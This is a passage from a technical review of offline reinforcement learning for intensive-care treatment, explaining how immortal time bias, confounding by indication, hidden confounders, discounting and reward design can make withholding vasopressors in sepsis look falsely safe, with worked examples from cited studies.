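| Started at hour six | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| Never started | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Delay appears to save eight lives per hundred, and never treating appears to kill everyone. The data contain no evidence that patients need the drug or that treatment can wait, but a researcher could easily conclude both. Yates and colleagues built a tool that does this kind of calculation for real studies. It uses the distributions of time to treatment and time to death to estimate how large a false benefit would appear if the treatment did nothing.

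The bias may have affected a published analysis of PMX-HA, a blood-filtering treatment. The analysis counted patients as treated only if they had completed two sessions 24 hours apart, so patients who died before the second session could not be in the treated group. *Suspected bias in selection criteria of target subpopulation and its validation*, a critique of the analysis, points out that the survival curve shows no deaths in that group until day three.

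A common remedy is landmark analysis, which picks a fixed time, groups patients by the treatment they have received by then, and follows only those still alive. With a landmark at hour six, the example gives 90 deaths among 450 patients in each group, correctly showing no difference. But the analysis excludes the 100 patients who died in the first six hours, so if delay had caused any of those deaths, it would have missed them.

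### Emulating a trial of start times

A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning each patient to a plan at the outset and counting every death from then on. In target trial emulation, researchers imitate this with records by writing the protocol of the trial they would like to run and then following it as closely as the data allow. One version for questions of timing is called clone-censor-weight. *Methodological Challenges of Emulating a Target Trial* (Cars, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study when to start a cholesterol-lowering drug after a heart attack.

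The first task is to fix a common time zero. For vasopressors, this could be the moment when a patient's pressure is still below 65 after adequate fluid, provided that the patient has not yet had a vasopressor and no order rules one out. Follow-up starts then for every patient, whatever happens next.

The researcher then copies each patient once for every start rule in the comparison, because at time zero the records don't yet show which rule each patient's treatment will follow. If the rules are "start at once" and "start at hour six", 1,000 patients become 2,000 copies, with 1,000 under each rule.

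Each copy stays in the analysis as long as the patient's actual treatment fits its rule. When a patient starts the drug at once, the researcher stops following, or *censors*, the copy under the late rule. When a patient waits, the researcher censors the copy under the early rule. A patient who waits and dies at hour three has not broken the late rule, so that death counts against waiting. The 50 deaths that the database recorded as untreated are therefore counted under the late rule.

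Censoring removes half the copies from each arm, and the ones that remain may not be typical. The researcher therefore weights them to stand in for those that dropped out:

weight = 1 / [P₁ × P₂ × … × P_j],

where P_j is the estimated probability that a patient with the same record up to hour j would still be following the rule after that hour. If the 1,000 patients are all alike, half follow each rule and every remaining copy gets a weight of 2. The early arm then has 2 × 140 = 280 deaths per 1,000 and the late arm has 2 × (50 + 90) = 280. Both come to 28%, as they should.

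When sicker patients get the drug sooner, the weights differ between patients. If doctors start at once in 80% of patients with high lactate and 20% of those with low lactate, a high-lactate patient who waits gets a weight of 5 and a low-lactate patient who waits gets 1.25. The late arm then has the same mix of lactate levels as the whole group. A patient with a weight of 5 counts as five patients in the result. The weights can balance only what the record contains.

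Another design starts a new small trial each time the comparison is possible. *Levosimendan in patients undergoing extracorporeal membrane oxygenation after cardiac surgery* studied a heart drug in patients on a machine that supports the circulation. On each day when at least one eligible patient started the drug, the researchers copied the records of all patients who were alive, still on the machine and not yet treated with the drug, and grouped the copies by whether the patient started it that day. A patient who waited four days before starting could therefore be in the waiting group on several of those days and later in the starting group.

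An emulated trial can still exclude deaths caused by delayed treatment. *A causal inference framework to compare the effectiveness of life‐sustaining ICU therapies* studied several treatments, including vasopressors in patients with sepsis. It counted patients as treated if they started within the first 24 hours and kept later starters in the control group. It also excluded stays shorter than a day, which removed anyone who died in intensive care on the first day, when a delay in treating shock may do much of its harm.

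### The same protections in a reinforcement learning data set

A reinforcement learning data set resembles the series of small trials in the levosimendan study. Each window is a new time zero, at which the method compares patients in the same state who received different actions. The method does not need to copy or censor patients, because its calculation assumes that the learned policy takes over from the next window.

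A properly built data set also counts deaths during the wait. Suppose the 1,000 patients' records are divided into six-hour windows, and 500 patients have a zero in the first window. Of these, 50 die in that window. The other 450 reach a state in which they get the drug, and 90 of them die. The value of the zero reflects all 140 deaths, so immortal time bias does not arise.

Researchers can lose this protection through the way they select patients. Jeter and colleagues included only patients who received a vasopressor, which excluded those who died waiting for one. Sun and Tang kept only stays with at least eight hours of data so they could compare all four window lengths on the same patients, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the selection. Discarding an incomplete final window has a similar effect if the patient died during it.

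The bias can also arise inside a single window. Suppose 100 patients are in shock at noon, their doctors all plan to start the drug at 15:00, and four die before then. A noon-to-16:00 window would code the four who died as untreated and the other 96 as treated. One-hour windows would code all 100 as untreated in the first hour, which would greatly reduce the problem.

Unlike a trial, the usual data set has no entry conditions. It includes every window of every stay, even when the patient doesn't need a vasopressor or is already on one. It also aligns patients by the estimated onset of infection, as the AI Clinician did, rather than by the onset of shock. Unless the researcher adds the number of hours already spent at low pressure, the man with pneumonia may look the same in his eighth window as in his seventh, although he has gone four more hours without the drug.

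The standard learning methods do not reweight patients within a state, so they depend on the state to capture how sick each patient was before the decision.

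## Correcting for sicker patients being treated more

Doctors give vasopressors to the patients they worry about most, and those patients die more often than others even when the drug helps them. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion *confounding by indication*, because the reason for giving the treatment (its indication) also affects the outcome. This confounding can make withholding the drug look safe, or even protective, when withholding it harmed every kind of patient.

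### A cohort of 10,000

Imagine 10,000 patients with low blood pressure, of whom 8,000 are mildly ill and 2,000 severely ill.

| Severity | Vasopressor | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Yes | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| Mild | No | 7,200 | 360 | 5% |
| Severe | Yes | 1,800 | 720 | 40% |
| Severe | No | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | Yes | 2,600 | 752 | 28.9% |
| All | No | 7,400 | 480 | 6.5% |

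Withholding the drug raises mortality in both groups. Yet over the whole cohort, untreated patients die less than a quarter as often as treated ones, because 69% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with only 3% of untreated patients. If a learning method put all 10,000 patients in one state, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, it would estimate the value of withholding the drug as 87 and of giving it as 42, so its policy would never treat anyone.

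The usual correction is to compare patients within each severity group and then combine the results using the mix of the whole cohort:

everyone treated: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 40% = 11.2%

no one treated: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16.0%

Withholding treatment therefore causes 4.8 more deaths per 100 patients, 4.0 of them among the severely ill. Weighting patients, as in an emulated trial, gives the same result. Only 10% of severely ill patients went untreated, so each of them counts as ten people.

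The estimate therefore uses 200 untreated severe patients to represent all 2,000, and most of the evidence of harm comes from them. The main worry is that they may have differed from the 1,800 who got the drug, since doctors who treat nine in ten severe patients usually have a reason for not treating the rest. Chance is a smaller worry, because the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference in the severe group runs from about 13 to 27 points. But that interval assumes the treated and untreated patients were alike. In the mild group, the one-point difference can't be distinguished from zero, despite the 8,000 patients.

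### When the record misses what the doctor saw

In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out that clinicians rely on what they see and on conversations with patients, and that records seldom hold this information in coded form. Doctors notice, for example, mottled skin, a confused answer or a patient who is tiring.

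Suppose the doctors in the cohort judged severity correctly at the bedside, but the database contains only a severity score. The score labels one severe patient in five as mild and one mild patient in eight as severe. These error rates are the same for patients who got the drug and those who didn't. Overall, the score is right for 86% of patients.

| Severity in the database | Deaths with vasopressor | Deaths without |
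|---|---|---|
| Severe | 580 of 1,540 (37.7%) | 141 of 1,060 (13.3%) |
| Mild | 172 of 1,060 (16.2%) | 339 of 6,340 (5.3%) |

Withholding the drug now looks protective in both groups. Of the 1,060 untreated patients scored as severe, 900 were actually mild, and their doctors knew it. After adjusting for the score, estimated mortality is 21.8% if everyone gets the drug and 7.4% if no one does. These estimates are closer to the truth than the raw figures, but they still wrongly suggest that the drug raises mortality.

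The man with pneumonia may be an example of this. His doctor may have waited because the fluid seemed to be working. If doctors who wait for that reason are usually right, untreated patients are healthier than their blood pressures suggest, and the harm of waiting is hard to detect. Free-text notes could recover some of the doctor's judgement that is missing from the structured data. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses such notes because structured data often fail to capture how a patient responded to treatment.

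### Dying patients who go untreated

The bias reverses when doctors withhold a drug from patients they expect to die, as they do under comfort care. The estimate here rests on so few people that a small number of such patients can distort it. If 67 of the 200 untreated severe patients were beyond help and all died, the other 133 had 53 deaths, or about 40%, the same mortality as the treated patients. The whole 20-point harm would then come from those 67 people, who make up less than 1% of the cohort.

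This bias can arise even when nobody decides to stop treatment. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. Heart failure itself also makes death more likely, so late antibiotics look more dangerous than they are.

A single data set can contain both kinds of patient, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A researcher can't tell from the outcomes alone which error is larger, and has to find out why the untreated patients weren't treated.

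### From one decision to many

Severity is harder to adjust for when treatment continues over several windows, because the first dose affects how sick the patient is when the doctor decides on the second.

Suppose 2,000 patients are in the same state, and 1,000 of them, chosen at random, get a vasopressor in the first window. Four hours later, 200 of the treated patients and 600 of the untreated ones are in severe shock. Preventing severe shock is the early dose's only effect. In the second window, doctors give the drug to 75% of the patients in severe shock and 25% of the others. Among patients in severe shock, 40% die with this later dose and 60% die without it. Among the others, 8% die with it and 10% die without it.

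| Vasopressor | Patients | Deaths | Raw mortality | Mortality if all 2,000 followed this course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both windows | 350 | 76 | 21.7% | 14.4% |
| First only | 650 | 90 | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| Second only | 550 | 188 | 34.2% | 27.2% |
| Neither | 450 | 120 | 26.7% | 40.0% |

In the raw figures, starting treatment late looks worse than not treating. This is confounding by indication again, because doctors mostly withheld the second dose from patients who had not gone into severe shock.

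Adjusting for severity in the second window corrects the comparison of second doses but biases the comparison of first doses. Among patients in severe shock who get the second dose, 40% die whether or not they had the first one, so the delay appears harmless. But starting late causes 12.8 more deaths per 100 patients than treating in both windows. The delay does this harm by putting people into severe shock, and comparing only patients who ended up equally sick leaves that harm out of the estimate.

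Patients in severe shock despite four hours of norepinephrine probably have a more dangerous infection than patients in severe shock who haven't had any. In real data, comparing the two groups can therefore make early treatment look harmful, which is worse than a false zero.

James Robins, an epidemiologist, introduced a solution in 1986 called the *g-formula*. Rather than holding later severity fixed, it lets severity take the course it would take under each plan:

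P(death under a₁, a₂) = Σ P(l | a₁) · P(death | a₁, l, a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the treatments in the two windows, l is the severity between them, and the sum runs over the levels of severity. For a late start, this is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 8% = 27.2%.

The weights used in emulated trials can also correct for sicker patients being treated more. A patient in severe shock had a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 of getting no drug in either window, so the weight is the inverse, 8. An untreated patient who stayed out of severe shock had a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 and gets a weight of about 2.7. With these weights, the 120 deaths in the last row become 800 among 2,000 weighted patients, which gives the correct death rate of 40%.

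The AI Clinician's value calculation is a g-formula applied one window at a time, because it averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by the probability of reaching each. Methods like this can therefore handle severity that changes under treatment. But they still assume that there are no unmeasured common causes, and this must hold at every decision. Namkoong and colleagues call this assumption *sequential ignorability* and say that it almost always fails when researchers don't know how the decisions were made.

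### States that mix mild and severe patients

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, traced a bias against aggressive treatment to the way researchers build states. They divided 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III into four-hour windows and used 200 states and 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. If one state holds both healthier patients, who get little treatment and mostly survive, and sicker patients, who get a lot and often die, the algorithm will choose the lower level of treatment for all of them. The cohort of 10,000 in a single state is an extreme example of this problem.

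Ordinary clustering makes such mixtures likely because it treats a difference in a trivial measurement much like a difference in an important one. Liu and colleagues first used canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted sums of a patient's measurements that correlated most strongly with the treatment given, survival and whether the patient met the criteria for sepsis or septic shock. They then clustered patients on the five best sums. They also included the past 12 hours of treatment, because a blood pressure of 65 means something different when the patient is on norepinephrine.

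They checked the result in the 15 states where septic shock was most common. With ordinary clustering, patients in shock received very different vasopressor doses from other patients in the same state, so the doctors had been acting on something that the state left out. After the change, the doses were similar.

This is good evidence that the new states were more uniform, but Liu and colleagues did not compare the doses that the policy recommended before and after the change, so the size of the bias against treatment is unknown. Some of it probably remained. Even with the new states, a policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluid had an estimated value not significantly different from the clinicians', which is hard to believe for a group that included patients in septic shock. For those patients, however, the learned policy chose the largest fluid volumes more often than clinicians did and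 the highest vasopressor doses less often, so it did not simply recommend less of everything.

Another problem is that their septic shock label requires a vasopressor, so it misses patients like the man with pneumonia while they wait for one. States built partly on that label may separate treated from untreated patients instead of sicker from less sick ones.

Liu and colleagues also reported that 69.9% of clinicians' actions were worse than the policy's choice, with 99% confidence. They obtained this confidence by resampling patients and refitting the model 100 times, which measures random variation but can't detect differences in severity that are missing from the records. They acknowledge that a doctor who knows more than the model may get better results even when the model assigns a lower value to the doctor's actions.

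### A gain that came from prognosis

Severity can also make a learned policy look better than it is. In the preprint *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026), of the Seoul company JLK, studied 44,894 patients at 20 Korean hospitals who had had an ischaemic stroke, the type caused by a clot. The policy chose among six options for preventing another stroke, including anticoagulants, antiplatelet drugs and statins. Rhee tried five families of algorithms and 14 rewards, but not every combination.

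The main outcome was disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). With a standard reward based on this score, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). One point on the scale corresponds to 0.167 in reward, so the gain was about 4% of a point.

Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 features measured before treatment, and replaced the raw score in the reward with the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A patient predicted to score 4 who ends up at 3 now counts as a success, and one predicted to score 1 who ends up at 2 counts as a failure. The apparent gain fell to 0.0033 (p = 0.132).

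The pattern was more striking with a reward that also penalised early worsening. The gain was 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) with this reward, but it fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291) when Rhee subtracted the predictable part of both the final score and the early worsening. It fell to −0.0065 when Rhee subtracted the predictable part of the final score alone. In 35,744 patients with one-year outcomes, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

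Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding" and attributes it to the reward encoding how sick patients were at the start. The explanation may be slightly different. Subtracting a prediction made before treatment changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it can't change the true gap between two policies for the same patients. If the estimated gap shrinks, either the algorithm has learned a different policy or the first estimate included, as an effect of treatment, differences in severity that the state and the fitted model didn't account for. The second possibility is the same problem that Liu and colleagues found in their states, although here it made the learned policy look better.

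Some of the gain may have been real. A loss of statistical significance doesn't prove that an effect is zero, and by Rhee's cautious estimate, the subtraction could remove up to 27% of a real benefit. Allowing for that gives a gain of about 0.0045, which is still tiny. The study also provides little evidence about adjustment over many decisions, because it included only two and 98.3% of the state features did not change between them.

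### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers can't adjust for what nobody recorded, but they can work out how strong it would have to be to overturn their result. This is called sensitivity analysis. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a simple summary, the *E-value*:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR is the ratio of the two risks, with the larger on top. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond everything already adjusted for, to explain the result away.

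In the severe group of the cohort, RR is 60/40 = 1.5, so E is about 2.4. At the lower end of the confidence interval, RR is 1.32 and E is 2.0. A hidden factor that doubled the risk of death and was twice as common among untreated patients could weaken the result enough that chance might explain it.

The two associations need not be equal. In the formula on which the E-value rests, from *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015), a hidden cause can distort a risk ratio by at most

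B = (RR_UD × RR_EU) / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1),

where RR_UD measures its link with death and RR_EU its imbalance between the treatment groups. A factor that triples mortality and is twice as common in the untreated group gives B = 6/4 = 1.5, just enough to remove the harm. Suppose that all 200 untreated patients had a failing heart and half of the treated ones did, and that 60% of people with a failing heart die, against 20% of the rest. Mortality would be 60% without the drug and 40% with it even if the drug did nothing.

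Studies of sepsis often report odds ratios, which overstate the risk ratio when deaths are common. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio before computing the E-value when at least 15% of patients have the outcome. In the severe group, the odds ratio is 2.25 and its square root is 1.5, which gives an E-value of 2.4. Using 2.25 directly would give 3.9 and make the result look much more robust to unmeasured confounding than it is.

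A large E-value can also be falsely reassuring. A researcher who ignored severity in the cohort would find that treated patients died 4.5 times as often as untreated ones, with an E-value of 8.4. But severe illness multiplies the risk of death by at least 10 and is 26 times as common among the treated, and both figures exceed the E-value. E-values are useful only to someone who has a fair idea of how strong the missing causes are, and in intensive care those causes can be very strong.

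Rhee reports an E-value of 18.4 for the gain of 0.0101 and argues that such checks miss confounding carried by the reward. This E-value is weak support for that argument because Rhee's non-standard conversion divides the gain by its standard error, so a small effect measured precisely can get a large E-value. The conversion turns a gain of 6% of a disability point into a risk ratio of about 9.4.

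### Bounds on the value of a policy

Another approach is to assume a limit on hidden confounding and calculate the best and worst results it allows. Namkoong and colleagues call this limit Γ (gamma). If two patients have identical records, hidden information can make the odds of treatment for one at most Γ times the odds for the other. With Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding.

In the severe group, nobody knows what mortality the 1,800 treated patients would have had without the drug. Γ = 2 allows their odds of death to be anywhere from half to double those of the 200 who went without. The same reasoning applies to how the 200 would have done with the drug. Leaving chance aside, the bounds are:

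| Γ | Extra deaths per 100 severe patients from withholding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 10 to 29 |
| 2 | 3 to 35 |
| 3 | −7 to 42 |
| No limit | −40 to 60 |

Once Γ exceeds 2.25, the data no longer support the conclusion that withholding treatment is harmful. For comparison, doctors treated 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, so recorded severity multiplied the odds of treatment by 81. An unrecorded bedside judgement with a fifth of that influence, measured in log odds, would be enough to leave the question open.

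Over many decisions, the bounds widen very quickly. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that does nothing. Half of the patients will do well regardless, and doctors, who can partly tell which ones, treat them slightly more often in each window. If Γ = 1.1, doctors treat 51.2% of the patients who will do well and 48.8% of the others. After 18 windows, the length of a 72-hour record, 70% of the patients treated every time do well, compared with 30% of those never treated. This difference would remain even with unlimited data.

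For this reason, Namkoong and colleagues developed a narrower method for cases where hidden information affects only one decision. They tested it in a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions, comparing two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Patients who were going to do better were more likely to get antibiotics, so standard estimates exaggerated the harm of withholding them. With the true Γ set at 5, the new bounds showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a cruder bound could no longer show this at 1.75.

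That is a large improvement. Assuming that only one decision is confounded may be reasonable for the first dose of antibiotics, but it is much less plausible for vasopressors, because the doctor reassesses the patient before every change of dose.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow hidden causes to affect every decision, provided that earlier treatment doesn't influence them. This covers a patient's lifelong frailty, but not a doctor's impression that the last litre of fluid helped. They warn that without this restriction, the bounds on a policy's value may have to be "exponentially conservative". They tried the method only on toy problems, such as a three-by-three grid with a hidden wind.

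Such bounds are often too wide to decide anything. With no limit on Γ, the range for one decision's effect on a patient's survival is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. A tight limit gives a usable answer, but that answer depends on the limit chosen, which can't be estimated from the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises readers to trust an estimate when the range is narrow and to collect more data when it is wide, but a narrow range is trustworthy only if the assumed Γ is large enough.

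Researchers can avoid bounds by using stand-ins for the hidden cause. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) extends one such approach, proximal causal inference, to continuous doses and long horizons. It gives a single estimate rather than a range, but requires further assumptions about how the stand-ins relate to the hidden cause. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that a list of chronic diseases could stand in for frailty, but such a list is a poor substitute for what a doctor saw at the time.

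Other researchers accept the range and choose the policy with the best worst case, an approach that *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develops further. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a related precaution of acting only when the lower bound exceeds a threshold. When the bound is too low, defaulting to the clinicians' usual care leaves patients no worse off than before. But if the default is no drug, uncertainty becomes a reason to withhold treatment, and severely ill patients would lose the most because untreated patients like them are the rarest.

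Bounds seem most useful when a single decision separates the options, such as whether to start norepinephrine in this window or the next. They will usually be too wide to be useful for a whole 72-hour policy. Kallus and Zhou recommend using them to guide further investigation, more data collection or a randomised trial. In the cohort, the obvious first step would be to review the charts of the 200 severely ill patients who never got the drug.

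## Choosing a reward when the outcome comes days later

Doctors might withhold a vasopressor on Monday morning and make a dozen other treatment decisions before the patient dies on Wednesday. Even if the researcher has adjusted for severity at each decision, the learning method has to divide the blame for the death among all of them. How it does this depends on the reward and on how heavily the researcher discounts it over time.

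### Passing a death back to earlier decisions

Suppose a woman with a kidney infection has low blood pressure in window 2, but her doctors don't start a vasopressor until window 4. By window 10 she is on the highest dose level, and she dies in window 15. The reward is −100 in that window and zero in all the others.

Many researchers learn values from such records with Q-learning. It starts with a guess, often zero, for the value of every action in every state, and corrects the guess after each recorded window:

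Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward in the window, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts when it comes one window later.

Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.95, and nobody else's record includes the woman's states. Suppose also that the maximum covers only actions recorded for each state, which here means the one she received. On the first pass through her record, only window 15 changes, from 0 to −50. On the second pass, part of the penalty reaches window 14. The penalty continues to move back one window per pass and reaches window 2 on the fourteenth. After many passes, window 15 has a value of −100, window 14 has −95 and window 2 has −51.

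In real data, other patients pass through the same states and get other doses, and the formula uses the best of those doses. If most patients who got a lower dose in her window 15 state survived, that state gets a high value. Her death then counts against the highest dose, and little of the penalty reaches window 2. This is reasonable if a lower dose would have saved her, but not if the patients on lower doses survived because they were healthier.

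An overestimated value can block the penalty in the same way. If the maximum also covered treatments that nobody had tried in the woman's states, their starting value of zero would keep the whole penalty in window 15. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) warns that Q-learning from fixed records can overestimate actions that the records seldom contain. It recommends conservative Q-learning, which adds a training term that lowers the values of such actions.

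### Why high doses near death gather blame

Suppose 200 patients have the same blood pressure, lactate and SOFA score in window 15. Half went without a vasopressor for eight hours early on, and the other half got one promptly.

| Early treatment | Dose in window 15 | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | High | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Delayed | Low | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Prompt | High | 20 | 3 | 15% |
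| Prompt | Low | 80 | 16 | 20% |

The high dose helps both groups. But if the state contains only current measurements, all 200 patients share one state, in which 43% of those given the high dose die, compared with 28% of those given the low dose. With survival scored +100 and death −100, the high dose has a value of 14 and the low dose 44, so the policy chooses the low dose.

The harm of the delay also disappears, because patients arrive in a state worth 44 whether or not they waited. If the state also records the untreated hours, the policy chooses the high dose for everyone, and the state is worth 0 after a delay and 70 after prompt treatment. If the two groups were alike at the start, that gap represents 35 extra deaths per 100 patients.

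Gottesman and colleagues say the clinical problem determines whether a state should include the last vasopressor dose, the total so far or every dose given. Liu and colleagues include the past 12 hours of treatment in their states. That would be too short to capture delay, because by window 6 it would no longer cover the woman's window 2. A running count of untreated hours at low pressure would still include window 2.

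### How discounting shrinks slow harm

A penalty of 100 that comes k windows after a decision counts as 100 × γᵏ at the time of the decision.

| Death comes after | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 windows | 86 | 97 | 100 |
| 13 windows | 51 | 88 | 100 |
| 20 windows | 36 | 82 | 100 |

Overdoses often kill quickly, while an untreated drop in blood pressure may kill through organ failure days later. Suppose an overdose causes five extra deaths per 100 patients after three windows, and withholding the drug causes ten after 20 windows. With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty is 4.3 points per patient for the overdose and 3.6 for withholding, so withholding looks less serious even though it kills twice as many people. With 0.99, the AI Clinician's factor, the penalties are 4.9 and 8.2, and withholding is correctly ranked as the worse error.

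The discount factor also has to suit the length of the window. If a researcher switches from four-hour to one-hour windows and keeps the factor at 0.95, a death 80 hours later is discounted 80 times instead of 20 and counts for less than 2 points out of 100. A factor of about 0.987 per hour would keep the original discount.

Discounting also mixes survival with length of stay. With a discount factor of 0.95, a survivor who leaves after three windows earns 86 points and one who leaves after 20 earns 36. In the cohort of Gottesman and colleagues, with 21% mortality and an average of 13 windows, the same factor reduces the clinicians' value from 58 to about 30. Because every hospital stay ends, the total reward is finite without discounting. For studying withheld treatment, a factor of 1 or very close to it seems better.

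### Rewarding survival alone

A reward based only on survival measures what patients care about most, and using it doesn't require assuming that any treatment works. But it gives very little information per patient. Gottesman and colleagues point out that a record can contain 20 decisions and only one outcome, so researchers can often judge only a whole series of decisions together. Nanayakkara (2022) notes that such sparse rewards require more data, which is a problem when the data set is fixed.

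In the earlier example, waiting one window raised mortality from 30% to 32%. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 8,400 patients per option, or 16,800 in a single state. That is nearly as many as the 17,083 admissions the AI Clinician learned from across all its states.

Researchers also have to decide which deaths to count. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) counted deaths within 48 hours of the last observation and reported a mortality of 9.6%. Gottesman and colleagues, using the same database, counted deaths within 90 days and found a mortality of 21%. The 48-hour rule would count the man with pneumonia as a survivor, because his 72 hours of data end 56 hours before he dies. His two untreated windows would then be credited with a success.

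### Rewarding intermediate scores

Many researchers add a reward in each window for changes in a severity score. *medDreamer* (2025) and *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) use the same formula for sepsis:

r = C₀ · [SOFA unchanged and above 0] + C₁ · (change in SOFA) + C₂ · tanh(change in lactate).

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The tanh function keeps the lactate term between −C₂ and C₂, however large the change. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics* sets C₀ to −0.025, C₁ to −0.125 and C₂ to −2, and adds 15 for survival or subtracts 15 for death. If the woman's SOFA score rises by two points and her lactate by 1 mmol/L while she waits, penalties of 0.25 for SOFA and 1.52 for lactate apply immediately, so the method doesn't have to trace them back from window 15.

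Under these weights, a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward as much as about 12 extra SOFA points. Doctors measure lactate only now and then. If a researcher fills the gaps with the last known value, the lactate term gives no penalty when nobody checks a patient's lactate.

Another problem with SOFA is that it counts vasopressor use as a sign of organ failure. A mean pressure below 70 mmHg scores one point, but any dose of norepinephrine scores three or four. With these weights, starting the drug immediately lowers the reward by at least 0.25, while leaving the patient untreated with an unchanged score lowers it by 0.025. Coming off the drug restores the lost reward, but the data may end before then.

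Blood pressure responds faster than SOFA, and a reward for keeping it above 65 mmHg would penalise each of the woman's untreated windows. But a policy would earn that reward for giving norepinephrine even if the drug saved nobody. If 100 patients with a pressure of 62 would all survive untreated, and norepinephrine raises the pressure of 90 of them above 65, the policy learns to treat all 100. Gottesman and colleagues warn that short-term targets such as blood pressure may not correspond closely to mortality.

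Two papers use smoothed versions of SOFA as the reward. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that SOFA suits sequential treatment better than the final outcome alone. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) also separately reports how reliably the policy steps up treatment when a patient deteriorates. This helps detect omissions, because a policy could score well on average while failing to respond to patients who get worse.

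The weight given to intermediate rewards can change which policies look good. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) studied ventilator settings in 1,118 admissions for COVID-19. Their intermediate reward measured gas exchange, and their final reward combined mortality, length of stay and where patients went after discharge. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in a first evaluation, but 44% of those performed poorly when the researchers changed the weights on the two rewards. The advantage of those policies depended on an arbitrary choice of weights, although this doesn't prove that they would cost lives.

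Other researchers compare reward designs directly. Tan and colleagues trained sepsis policies with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the reward. They compared rewards based on death alone, a SOFA and lactate score, and an early-warning score from vital signs with their own reward learned from clinical notes. *medR* (2026) compares outcome-only, SOFA-only and mixed rewards for sepsis, and reports that, in its own cohort, a ventilation reward from earlier work gave too little feedback. Any ranking of rewards needs a measure that doesn't favour one of them. Mortality is the natural choice, but it brings back the problem of sparse data.

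Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer*, argue that reward design is the bottleneck for this kind of research and that researchers should benchmark and publish it in its own right. The SOFA example supports their argument, since a widely used score can penalise the treatment under study.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Intermediate rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they have the form

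F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the *potential*, is a number that depends only on the state and is zero once the stay has ended. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999, and the technique is called potential-based shaping.

The proof works because the intermediate terms cancel. Suppose Φ is −2 times the SOFA score and γ is 1. A patient whose score goes from 8 to 11 to 6 receives rewards of −6, +10 and, when the stay ends, +12, for a total of 16. A patient whose score goes from 8 to 5 receives +6 and then +10, also a total of 16. The total depends only on the starting score, so it raises the value of every policy by the same amount. But the first patient still receives the −6 as soon as the score rises to 11, which can speed up learning.

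The SOFA-change term in the sepsis formula has this form only if there is no discount and the researcher sets the final potential to zero. The lactate term never has this form, because the tanh function gives one large rise less weight than several small falls that add up to the same amount. If lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one window and then falls by 1 mmol/L in each of the next four, it ends where it began, but the lactate term adds about 4.1 points to the patient's total reward. That is more than a quarter of the reward for survival, whereas a patient whose lactate stayed at the starting level would get no points from this term.

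Shaping can't correct a biased comparison. If the states mix patients treated late with patients treated promptly, shaping doesn't change which policy looks best.

### Whether severity scores respond to recorded treatment

Intermediate scores are useful only if treatment affects them measurably. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested this on the hourly records of 33,779 intensive-care patients. They trained 81 models to predict changes in SOFA and two other severity scores 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. Some models used both the patient's condition and the treatments given over the following hours, while others used only one.

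The researchers then gave the models the actual doses, zeros or randomly shuffled doses. The prediction error barely changed, varying by at most 0.1 standard deviations for SOFA and 0.05 for the other scores. Models trained without the doses did about as well as models trained with them.

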